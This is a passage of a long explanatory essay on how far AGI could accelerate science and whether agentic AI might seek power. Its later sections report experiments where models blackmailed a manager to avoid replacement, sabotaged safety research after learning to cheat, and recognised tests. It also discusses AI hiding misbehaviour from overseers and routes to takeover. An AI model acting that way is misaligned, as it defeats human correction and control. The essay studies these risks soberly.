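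If eight years of a ten-year project are spent thinking (a = 0.8), AI that thinks 100 times faster cuts those eight years to about a month. The other two years remain, so the whole project goes about 4.8 times faster. If thinking takes only five of the ten years, the project goes about twice as fast.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Instant thinking |
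|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a century of progress in a decade, which is a tenfold speed-up. A field cannot speed up that much if physical steps take more than a tenth of its current research time, unless AI shortens those steps too.

The formula assumes that AI can't reduce the physical work. If better thinking also cut that work to a quarter, a project that is half thinking would go 7.7 times as fast instead of twice as fast. So people can disagree about how large the thinking share is, or about how far AI could shrink the physical work.

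### Amodei's "marginal returns to intelligence"

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's head Dario Amodei asks how much a little more intelligence adds when everything else stays the same, which he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence". An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and he thinks shortages of other things can limit the benefit of more intelligence in the same way.

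Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. They would still have to wait for cells to grow and for people to reply. They might also lack data, as in particle physics, where there are many theories and too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Human laws and habits would constrain the AIs, and they could not break the laws of physics.

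He expects these limits to slow progress most at first and less over time, because intelligent systems can find ways around them, such as a test on cells that might replace a test on animals. He predicts that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He estimates that more than half of progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. A few researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy searching. He guesses that AI could make them at least ten times as often, but he doubts that it could fit a century of progress into one year, since some experiments have to follow others.

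One of his examples is the 25-year delay before biologists turned CRISPR into a gene-editing tool, but a lack of insight was only part of the reason. In 2005 several groups worked out what the CRISPR repeats were for by matching the DNA between them to the DNA of known viruses. They could do that only because other biologists had put enough viral genomes into databases by then. A brilliant biologist in 1990 would have had little to compare the DNA with. Successful researchers also tend to get more money and better equipment, so their repeated success isn't due purely to skill.

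Amodei calls his figures guesses, and he runs a company that sells AI. But his claims are more specific than those of most people on either side, and evidence from medicine and AI research is relevant to several of them.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, and the spread of those products. In his slides on the subject, Narayanan gives language models as an example of a method and an AI code editor as an example of a product. In early adoption, individuals use the editor to write simple apps. People then adapt their habits and organisations to the new tools.

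Each stage has its own speed. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in fields where mistakes can kill, the use of AI lags decades behind what it can technically do, because institutions and regulators take time to adjust. They also think test scores measure progress in methods but are a poor guide to how useful a product is. Hospitals have reason to be slow. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before an independent study in 2021 found that it missed about two thirds of cases.

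Their argument about AI applies equally to anything AI invents. A new battery still needs a factory, and a new drug needs doctors willing to prescribe it.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that effects can arrive gradually at first without AI being like earlier technologies. That is a fair point, because slow adoption in hospitals is weak evidence about a technology that could eventually do the hospital administrator's job too. Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's view rose after GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, disappointed many people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published the following month, they called the increased interest strange, since their thesis doesn't depend on how impressive any one model is. By the same reasoning, the much stronger models of 2026 don't refute it. A better test would be how quickly hospitals, builders and regulators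 change what they do.

### Weak links in the economy

Economists have turned the same idea into models of whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a chain of tasks that all have to be done. They write total output as Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), where Yᵢ is the output of task i and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. They set σ below 1, so tasks can't fully replace one another. Even if every task but one became infinitely productive, total output could not exceed the output of the remaining task.

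At σ = 0.5 the formula becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …). With two tasks that each produce 1 unit, total output is one half. Making one task infinitely productive doubles the total to 1, the same doubling that the speed-up formula gives for a project that is half thinking.

Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to the American economy since 1950. In it, machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If businesses had given machines no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost. Growth came mostly from giving machines new tasks, because making them better at the old ones soon ran into weak links. They asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic".

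They then let automation also speed up research. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links.

These dates are uncertain. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), written earlier the same month, quotes the paper as predicting that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a detectable explosion will come some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor (2026), a blogger who found much of Jones's reasoning sensible, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The blogger attributes the difference to automation arriving earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. So the model can't settle how fast AI will take over the remaining tasks, because its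 users have to assume the answer or infer it from the past.

Jones, a weak-link economist, still thinks AI "will likely be the most transformative technology of the modern era", although he expects modest growth for a decade or two (quoted in the blog Conversable Economist, 2026). This is close to the effect claim, but with a long delay. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) adds that weak links may slow the benefits of AI while speeding up the risks. An economy needs nearly all its links to work, but someone who wants to do harm only has to break one, for example by using AI to hack the financial system.

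### Hanson and "Whither Manufacturing?"

Robin Hanson raised a different objection in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project might improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, perhaps by obtaining molecular manufacturing. Hanson replied that capable systems contain a huge number of small skills and improvements, which different people worked out in different places. He argued that a project would have to reproduce them all if it cut itself off, and that if it traded with everyone else, both it and its trading partners would gain a great deal.

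Many people picture nanotechnology as a fridge-sized machine that makes almost anything from a digital design and a few cartridges of chemicals. In his post "Whither Manufacturing?", Hanson argued that they had generalised too far from the personal computer, since production does not have to become more local. Doubling the height, width and depth of a chemical tank lets it hold eight times as much but takes only about four times as much steel. Large plants therefore make many materials more cheaply than small ones, especially when they are near their raw materials.

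Factories account for about 15% of world output, and the rest comes from work such as farming, building, transport and nursing. Even if factory products took no time or money to make and nothing else changed, the speed-up formula would give a gain of less than a fifth. The calculation leaves out products that nobody can make today, which is where Drexler's supporters expect most of the benefit.

Hanson thinks machines as capable as people would change a great deal. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, he expected emulated brains to make the world economy double every month or so. But he disputes the idea that one project could leap from intelligence to control of everything else. The history of AI since 2008 mostly fits his picture. Developers trained their models on the writing of millions of people and bought chips from an industry spread over several countries, and several companies are now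 close competitors.

### Fewer and better experiments

The best reply to all these objections is that thinking can replace physical work. AlphaFold's predictions, for example, have replaced many measurements of protein shapes. A chemist with a good theory can work out which nine experiments out of ten to skip. Better thinking can also improve the remaining experiments, so that each measures more things at once, and produce robots that run them all night.

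Clinical trials are an especially clear case because statisticians know that the number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect a trial has to detect. If a drug shifts patients' results by a fifth of the usual spread between patients, a trial needs about 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of a clear answer. If the effect is four times as large, 25 people in each group are enough. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. He notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months and thinks they could arguably have done so in about two.

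But a stronger drug must still be tested for harm. If a side effect affects one person in a thousand, a trial needs about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Some harms appear only after years. COVID-19 vaccines were also unusually easy to test, because so many people were catching the disease that researchers soon had enough cases to compare the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups.

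### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics has moved fastest, and it needs no laboratory, factory or patients. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, including computer-checkable versions of many proofs. *Retraction Watch* counted 722 manuscripts in the release. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error and revised fourteen others. That is few mistakes for a release of this size, though mathematicians will need much longer to read the rest.

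More thinking solved these problems without new instruments or new data, so a lack of thinking must have held them back. This is the clearest support for premise 3 in any field.

But it may not carry over to other fields, even in part. A computer can check a formal proof, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts and reward the ones that work. Mathematics may have advanced first partly because it is easy to train for, and not only because it has no physical steps. A field with neither advantage, such as the study of ageing, could be slow for both reasons.

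### AI research in 2026

AI research lies between mathematics and biology, because researchers do most of their work on a computer but have to test their ideas, and the tests use a lot of expensive computing power. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, studying internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees.

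METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The Rundown AI gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate also depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and according to Lorica it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that evidence.

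Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates what such a result implies about researchers' productivity. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power, and AI assistance did not speed that up. For the overall pace to double, software must therefore have improved perhaps two and a half to three times as fast. Finding better software also takes experiments, and the easiest improvements are found first, so Cotra concludes that AI may have made the researchers about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally estimated twelve times.

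These numbers give a rough estimate of the thinking share. If researchers work twelve times as fast and progress is 1.9 times as fast, the speed-up formula gives a share of just over half. If we count only software and it improves 2.5 times as fast, the share is about two thirds. In both cases, limited computing power already cancels most of the researchers' speed-up.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Making progress 2.5 times as fast then requires researchers to be 5.3 times as productive if computing power stays on its old path, but only three times as productive if the company has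 also doubled the computing power for experiments. Counting this extra computing power, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

In Tadepalli's formula, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments, though it takes a great deal of it. In Jones and Tonetti's formula it can't, and progress eventually reaches a limit. Data from a single year at one company can't show which is right, because gradual progress looks the same early on whether or not there is a distant limit.

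*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR has so far observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. Mowshowitz also notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so at least one well-informed forecaster had overestimated the effect of bottlenecks.

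OpenAI's agents still need human help with many tasks. In October, they completed without help 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers had also changed which tasks they handed over, so the models may have improved less than the rates did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Neither task involves laboratory work. Some of what holds AI research back is therefore thinking that AI can't yet do reliably, and better AI would remove that limit.

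OpenAI's earlier report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks. Computing power may also become a tighter limit. Researchers were each running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power, so the record doesn't show how much of the increase was due to AI. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. According to The Rundown AI, the people interviewed for the November report still criticised the agents' research judgement, though they credited OpenAI's coding agent with helping to find key ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra.

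Anthropic has tried to measure the share of its research that AI leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though Claude itself supplied some of the ratings. If AI had made that 26% instant and changed nothing else, the work would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. If METR's figure of 1.9 is right, AI must also have sped up the work that people led, or something other than AI, such as more computing power, must explain much of the difference.

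### AI-designed drugs

Drug development has much longer physical steps. A drug typically needs around five years of discovery and laboratory tests, then eight of trials and review. If AI cut the first five years to one, the whole process would take nine years instead of thirteen, making it 1.4 times as fast. Even if AI cut those five years to zero, the process would be only 1.6 times as fast.

Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease, follows this pattern. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug targets and to design the molecule. Insilico says this took about 18 months, much less than usual. Trials in people began around the start of 2022. In June 2025 Zuojun Xu and colleagues published the results of a 12-week trial with 71 patients. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres among those on the highest dose and fell by 20 among those on a placebo. This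 is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 people. By then the drug had spent about twice as long in trials as in design, and it still needed a larger trial.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, went further. Its designers used software that combined the physics of molecules with machine learning, and in December 2025 the drug company Takeda announced success in two large final-stage trials. At that time, regulators had not approved any drug with an AI-designed molecule.

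AI could also help by choosing drugs that are more likely to work. About nine out of ten drugs that enter trials fail. If AI doubled the success rate, the same trials would produce twice as many drugs, but none would arrive sooner, so the speed-up formula would not capture the gain. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues looked for such an effect in 2024. Of 24 AI-discovered molecules that had finished the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, 21 had succeeded, well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, 4 out of 10 had succeeded, which is about normal.

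Ten drugs are too few to rule out a real improvement, and all of them came from much weaker AI than the models of 2026. But the figures match what biologists would expect. Designers can predict fairly well whether a molecule will be absorbed or poison the liver. They often don't know whether blocking a protein will cure the disease, and at present the only way to find out is to try it in patients. AI has shortened the time before trials, but there is little evidence so far that it has shortened the trials.

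### Automated laboratories and chip factories

Laboratory robots can speed up the physical part of research. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory mixes powders, heats them and uses X-rays to identify the result, with AI choosing the recipes. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They thought that in most cases the software had misidentified known compounds as new ones. The robots had mixed and heated the powders quickly, but the mistakes came from interpreting the X-ray data, which is a kind of thinking.

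Later projects have been more modest and more convincing. In 2025 Milad Abolhassani's group at North Carolina State University described a robotic system for making quantum dots, semiconductor crystals a few nanometres wide. Earlier systems waited for each reaction to finish before measuring it. The new one keeps the chemicals flowing and measures them every half second, so it collects at least ten times as much data. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had directed a robotic laboratory through more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside living cells and had cut the cost of production by 40%. People still had to prepare and load the ingredients.

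In both cases the reactions were fast and small, and a machine could measure the result. Many useful properties take longer to test. An engineer who wants to know whether an alloy will survive 20 years in a jet engine can heat it further to speed up the damage, but then has to check that the extra heat hasn't caused damage of a different kind.

Chipmaking is slower still. A silicon disc spends about three months in an advanced factory, so engineers who change the process may wait that long to see the full effect. TSMC, the leading manufacturer, began building its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached large-scale production there at the end of 2024. AI can improve chip designs within weeks, but making the chips still requires factories that take years to build.

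Molecular manufacturing is harder to judge because few people have tried it. CBN Nano Technologies successfully redesigned one of its molecular tools, which suggests that better thinking would help a great deal at this stage. But nobody knows how many rounds of trial and error it would take to get from the company's experiments to a working factory.

### How large the thinking share is in each field

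The shares below are judgements about work as people do it now. They would change if researchers learned to replace experiments with calculation.

| Field | Share of time that is thinking | What takes up the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Nearly all | Checking long proofs |
| AI research | Half to two thirds | Computing power for experiments |
| Protein design | About half | Making and testing the proteins |
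| New materials | A third to a half | Making samples, identifying them and testing how long they last |
| Brain research and implants | About a third | Imaging tissue, surgery and years of follow-up |
| Drug development as a whole | A quarter to a third | Clinical trials |
| Chip fabrication | A quarter or less | Building factories and waiting for test chips |
| Molecular manufacturing | Unknown | Positioning molecules one at a time |

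Premise 3 is therefore true of mathematics, roughly half true of AI research, and mostly false of medicine and chipmaking as people practise them today. AGI would advance some of the four NBIC fields much sooner than others.

In the slower fields, the case for AGI depends on how much it could shorten the physical work. Suppose thinking takes up a third of the work in medicine and AI makes it instant. To reach the tenfold speed-up that Amodei predicts, AI would also have to speed up the trials and laboratory work almost sevenfold. The development of the COVID-19 vaccines came close to that, with a very effective product and a widespread disease. A drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease would be far harder to speed up, because researchers have to wait for healthy people to fall ill unless they can find an early sign in the blood or brain that reliably predicts who will.

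## Whether AGI differs because it can act on its own

AGI might carry the largest risk even if it did little to speed up medicine or chipmaking. A virus doesn't study the people trying to stop it, and a molecular machine would not pretend to be harmless until its owners stopped checking. An AI system with goals might do both. The argument from agency runs as follows:

1. People will build AI systems that make plans and carry them out in pursuit of goals.
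2. Some of those goals will differ from what people want.
3. Many different goals give a system a reason to seek power.
4. People may fail to correct the error in time.

Joy mainly feared what people would do with dangerous technologies, but AGI could cause harm even if everyone involved meant well and the system hated no one. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe the danger as indifference, in which an AI finds a use for energy that people need to live.

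### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, sets out a detailed version of this argument. It covers AI systems that outperform the best people at some task that brings power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. The systems must also make and act on plans, using models of the world accurate enough to predict what they would gain from power over people. A system can meet these conditions without being an AGI, for instance if it excels only at hacking.

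Carlsmith estimated how likely each premise was to come true by 2070, assuming that the ones before it did.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
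| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. The first two premises look much more likely to be true now than in 2021, because companies already sell AI agents that plan and do research. If both were certain and the other numbers stayed the same, the total would be about 10%.

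Carlsmith calls these numbers unstable, and his low and high estimates for the premises gave overall probabilities from about 1% to 40%. Multiplying many probabilities can also mislead, because someone who is reluctant to give any premise more than 80% will get a low overall probability for any argument with enough steps.

An AI's goals can be faulty without leading to catastrophe. Carlsmith imagines a system that manages an electricity grid and, during certain storms, wrongly sends power to only one of two towns. This could do a lot of harm, but engineers could switch the system off. The system would be far more dangerous if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted removal.

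AI systems can learn to seek resources without being told to. OpenAI trained two teams of AI players to play a simple game of hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, but they learned to take the ramps and lock them away so the seekers could not use them. This is weak evidence about the real world, because the designers had made the objects useful and did not discourage the players from taking them.

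### A virus, a company and an AI that only answers questions

A virus can adapt to people's defences without planning anything. The Omicron variant spread widely among vaccinated people in late 2021 because its mutations had changed the parts of the virus that many antibodies recognise. Evolution can also defeat a safety test. Carlsmith describes an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Ofria measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that copied themselves faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to stop copying themselves during the test and start again afterwards.

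Adaptation therefore doesn't require goals, and neither does something that looks like deception. But evolution responds only to defences that organisms have already met, whereas a planner can prepare for a defence that nobody has built yet. Smallpox infected only people, so it died out once vaccination had stopped the last outbreaks. A planner in the same position could have looked for another host years earlier.

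Agents that are not individual people are nothing new, since companies plan, hide evidence and change their strategies. American tobacco companies had evidence by the 1950s that smoking caused cancer, and they publicly disputed it for decades. Carlsmith counts companies as human because people do the companies' thinking and human values limit what the companies do. For example, insiders eventually exposed the tobacco companies. A company run entirely by copies of one AI might have no insiders willing to expose it.

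Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a more hopeful comparison with countries, which often seek power without trying to wipe out their rivals. A country may care at least a little about people elsewhere, and an AI might too. But countries consist of people, so the comparison is only weak evidence of what an AI would care about.

An AI that only answers questions is harder to classify. Carlsmith would call it an agent if it chose its answers to bring about some result, but not if it just wrote a good business plan on request. Someone still has to act on its answers, and can refuse to. Such a system could be dangerous even without goals because, as Nielsen argues, an obedient AI can give dangerous knowledge to the wrong person. A developer can also easily let the same model act on its own by connecting it to a web browser and a bank account.

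### Whether most goals lead to power

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He also argues for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would still find many of the same things useful, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects that it is easy to move from the modest claim that power would help agents achieve many goals to the claim that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The modest claim doesn't imply that agents will pursue power at all, let alone to that extent. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's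 welfare. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin adds that even the modest claim needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asked what a superintelligence would do if its desires were random. He found that it would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its current desires and keep more choices open. He found no general tendency to acquire resources or protect its own survival. For example, if its only goal were to bring someone milk as soon as possible, gathering resources would slow it down.

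In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues published theorems that seem to support the fear. In a simplified example, an AI can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or keep running and choose among nine others. If each of the ten states is equally likely to be its favourite, it will keep running nine times out of ten.

Thorstad replies that the same reasoning would make AI easy to control. Developers could add a hundred harmless states in which the AI counts sheep, and most random goals would then favour counting sheep. An intelligent system would probably see those states as much the same, but in that case we can't learn much about shutdown by counting states either. Developers also don't pick goals at random. There are many more ways to harm an old woman than to help her across the road, but most people want to help because of how they were raised.

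In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original idea. He counts a position as more powerful if it lets an agent bring about a wider range of outcomes, and he proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose such a position in some cases. But many positions can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out any one and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise the chance of any one to 25% and leave the others at about 8% each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome will rule it out, while an agent that only wants to bring one about will raise its chance to 25%, because ruling out a different outcome would raise that chance to only about 11%.

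Judging which option gives an agent more power requires knowing something about its goals. Tarsney makes an exception for near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost anything, which nearly every agent in his model would want if getting it meant giving up little enough else. He expects the idea that agents seek power to be much less predictive in a world where many agents compete and none can hope to dominate.

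In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith (2025) accepts that he had left instrumental convergence too vague. An AI must also compare trying to seize power with its best alternative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it values success at 100, failure at 0 and continued cooperation at 60. Trying to take over makes sense only if the chance of success is above 60%. If the attempt would require lying, and the AI dislikes lying enough to take 20 points off either outcome, the chance must be above 80%.

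Developers can therefore make a system safer by changing its goals or what it can do, and neither method has to be perfect if the other helps. Both would work less well on a system that could easily take over in many ways, because it could choose one that didn't conflict with its goals. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligence would be in that position if AI improved very quickly, though he thinks people may be able to prevent this.

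Thorstad shows that these arguments don't establish that AI systems would try to disempower humanity. His critique leaves that possibility open, and even a one-in-twenty chance would be very serious. In a 2015 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Goertzel similarly complained that people discussed terrible outcomes as if they were likely rather than merely possible. He also thought the danger came mainly from designs that maximise a reward, not from AI in general. How likely these outcomes are depends on what goals training produces, which researchers can test.

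### Experiments with misaligned models

Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong in small ways. For example, a simulated gardener rewarded for having few dry tomatoes in view put a bucket over its head. But he doubts that language models would make catastrophic mistakes of this kind, because they understand what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

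Several experiments in 2025 suggest that a model that gives good answers may still behave badly. In June, Anthropic published tests in which 16 models from several developers acted as email agents in fictional companies. Models from every developer did something harmful in at least some cases, such as blackmailing a manager who planned to replace them. Some acknowledged that this was wrong and did it anyway. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to achieve their goals, so the results don't show how often this would happen in ordinary work.

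In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model which had learned to cheat on programming tasks also tried to sabotage safety research in 12% of trials, though nobody had trained it to do so. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, the bad behaviour largely stopped spreading to other tasks.

Training can also reduce deception directly. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, described a method that cut secret rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But the trained model recognised more often that it was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. It also judged that systems at the time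 were not capable enough to escape human control, but companies have since released much stronger models.

These experiments support the premise that an AI's goals can differ from what its developers want, and they give some reason to doubt that tests will reveal the difference. They are much weaker evidence that AI systems would seek power over all of humanity. Blackmail to avoid replacement is far more limited than that, so Thorstad's doubt about scale still applies.

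### Whether AI can stay a tool

If nobody built AI agents, the argument would fail at its first premise. Convergence's *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* discusses a proposal by Drexler, who also proposed assemblers, that advanced AI could consist of many limited services with no broad goals. Carlsmith imagines splitting a chief executive's planning among separate programs that suggest plans, predict profits and check that the plans are legal. But he points out that the programs could act as an agent together even if none did alone.

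Customers also want agents. Someone who needs a website would usually prefer a system that builds it to one that explains how. The idea that people will use only passive tools is therefore already out of date. It is more plausible that companies, courts and regulators will keep agents under control much as they do other technologies, as Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology suggests.

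People already work safely with others who have different goals. Carlsmith gives the example of a contractor who wants money for himself. The contractor doesn't have access to the client's bank account, and the law gives him a reason not to steal. These protections work less well if he is much better at hacking than the bank is at stopping him. If AI systems had that kind of advantage, people might need other AI systems to watch the most capable ones, and the systems doing the watching would have to be trustworthy too.

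Public institutions can also learn from early failures. Carlsmith notes that some countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and that people have held back from human cloning largely for ethical reasons. But a warning doesn't always lead to a solution. Governments still have not solved climate change, although a scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. AI may also hide problems in a way that carbon dioxide cannot, because a more capable system may be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would catch. A fall in incidents could therefore mean that AI had become safer or better at hiding its misbehaviour.

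Even people who knew the risk might be unwilling to stop using AI. Carlsmith compares this to having captive chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and can quickly design a vaccine. In a pandemic, there would be enormous pressure to let them design one, and anyone who refused to use them might lose business or military advantages to those who did use them.

### The physical means an AI would need

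Even if an AI wanted power and nobody stopped it early, it would need physical means to do harm on the largest scale, so its danger would depend partly on biotechnology, robotics and manufacturing. In May 2025 RAND published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. According to The Sociable, the study concluded that extinction was not plausible by any of these routes unless someone was trying to cause it, and that even then they would face major obstacles. Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, wrote in Scientific American that causing extinction would be very hard but that the team could not rule it out.

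This finding partly supports the argument from agency, because an AI with goals could be the one trying. It also shows how much such an AI would need. For example, RAND's researchers considered mass-producing extremely powerful greenhouse gases a true extinction threat, but that would take factories, and they were unsure how AI would help.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI in control of the world would need little technology to wipe out humanity and could take as long as it liked. Governments have killed whole populations with simple weapons. But this argument assumes that the AI has already gained control, and the means available to it matter most before then.

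Some ways an AGI might gain control depend very little on the other technologies. Carlsmith's list includes stealing money, hiring or deceiving people, and influencing politics. Dictators have taken over countries without inventing any technology. The objection that AGI depends on the other technologies is therefore stronger against the claim that it could cause extinction than against the claim that it could cause a permanent loss of human control, which would also be an existential catastrophe.

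AI also depends on people to keep it running. If everyone died tomorrow, power stations would soon stop, and nobody would replace broken chips. An AI whose goal required it to survive would need robots that could run mines, power stations and chip factories before it could do without people. This dependence would not protect people from an AI whose goal didn't require it to last.

If an AI needs biology or robotics to cause the most harm, safeguards in those fields also protect people against AI, even if no one knows the AI's goals. Screening DNA orders, for example, can stop an AI as well as a terrorist. Owners of automated factories and armed drones can require a person's approval for dangerous actions and keep an off switch that doesn't rely on the software that runs the machines.

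Protecting only one field would do less against a planner than against a natural hazard. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI has a 30% chance of succeeding with a pathogen, 20% by hacking and 10% with drones, and that it can try only once. Blocking the pathogen route completely would lower its chance of success only from 30% to 20%, because it would switch to hacking, which a natural virus can't do when vaccines stop it.

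Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* suggests an order in which to protect these fields, though it covers people misusing AI rather than AI acting on its own. It lists biological weapons and cyberattacks as near-term dangers, autonomous drones as an intermediate one and nanoweapons as a long-term one. Robots deserve attention earlier than this list implies, because they could also end AI's dependence on people. A technician who loads every sample in a laboratory can ask what the experiment is for, and full automation removes that check unless the laboratory's owner deliberately replaces it.

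## Whether AGI should come before or after the others

If an AGI would need robots and automated laboratories to do the most harm, it matters whether they already exist when it arrives. Order also matters because a trustworthy AGI might protect people from dangerous inventions that came after it. Bostrom discussed how to compare the possible orders in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

### Technological completion and differential development

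Scientists often say that holding back dangerous research is futile because someone else will do it. Bostrom points out that they rarely say this when a government offers them more money, although the same reasoning would make the extra money a waste. National self-interest might explain the difference. Suppose a technology brings a small benefit to the country that invents it and a larger harm to the whole world. If the harm will come anyway, each country may as well try to invent the technology first and get the benefit.

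The futility objection relies on what Bostrom calls the technological completion conjecture. This is the claim that people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as research and development do not effectively stop. The conjecture doesn't include a timeline, and the wait can be long. Wheeled suitcases became common only after 1970, although wheels and luggage had existed for thousands of years. Research might also stop, for instance because of a catastrophe.

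Even if the conjecture is true, people can affect when a technology arrives, who builds it and what protection exists by then. Bostrom therefore recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up those that reduce it. A government following this principle might fund vaccines against whole families of viruses and refuse to fund experiments that make viruses spread more easily. Someone else might still do the experiments, but probably later, when the vaccines were ready.

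### State risks and step risks

Whether it is better to hurry depends on the kind of danger. A state risk lasts as long as the world stays in a certain condition. Asteroid impacts are a state risk, and so is nuclear war while rival countries keep large arsenals. A disaster with a 0.1% chance of happening each year has about a 1% chance of happening over a decade and nearly a 10% chance over a century.

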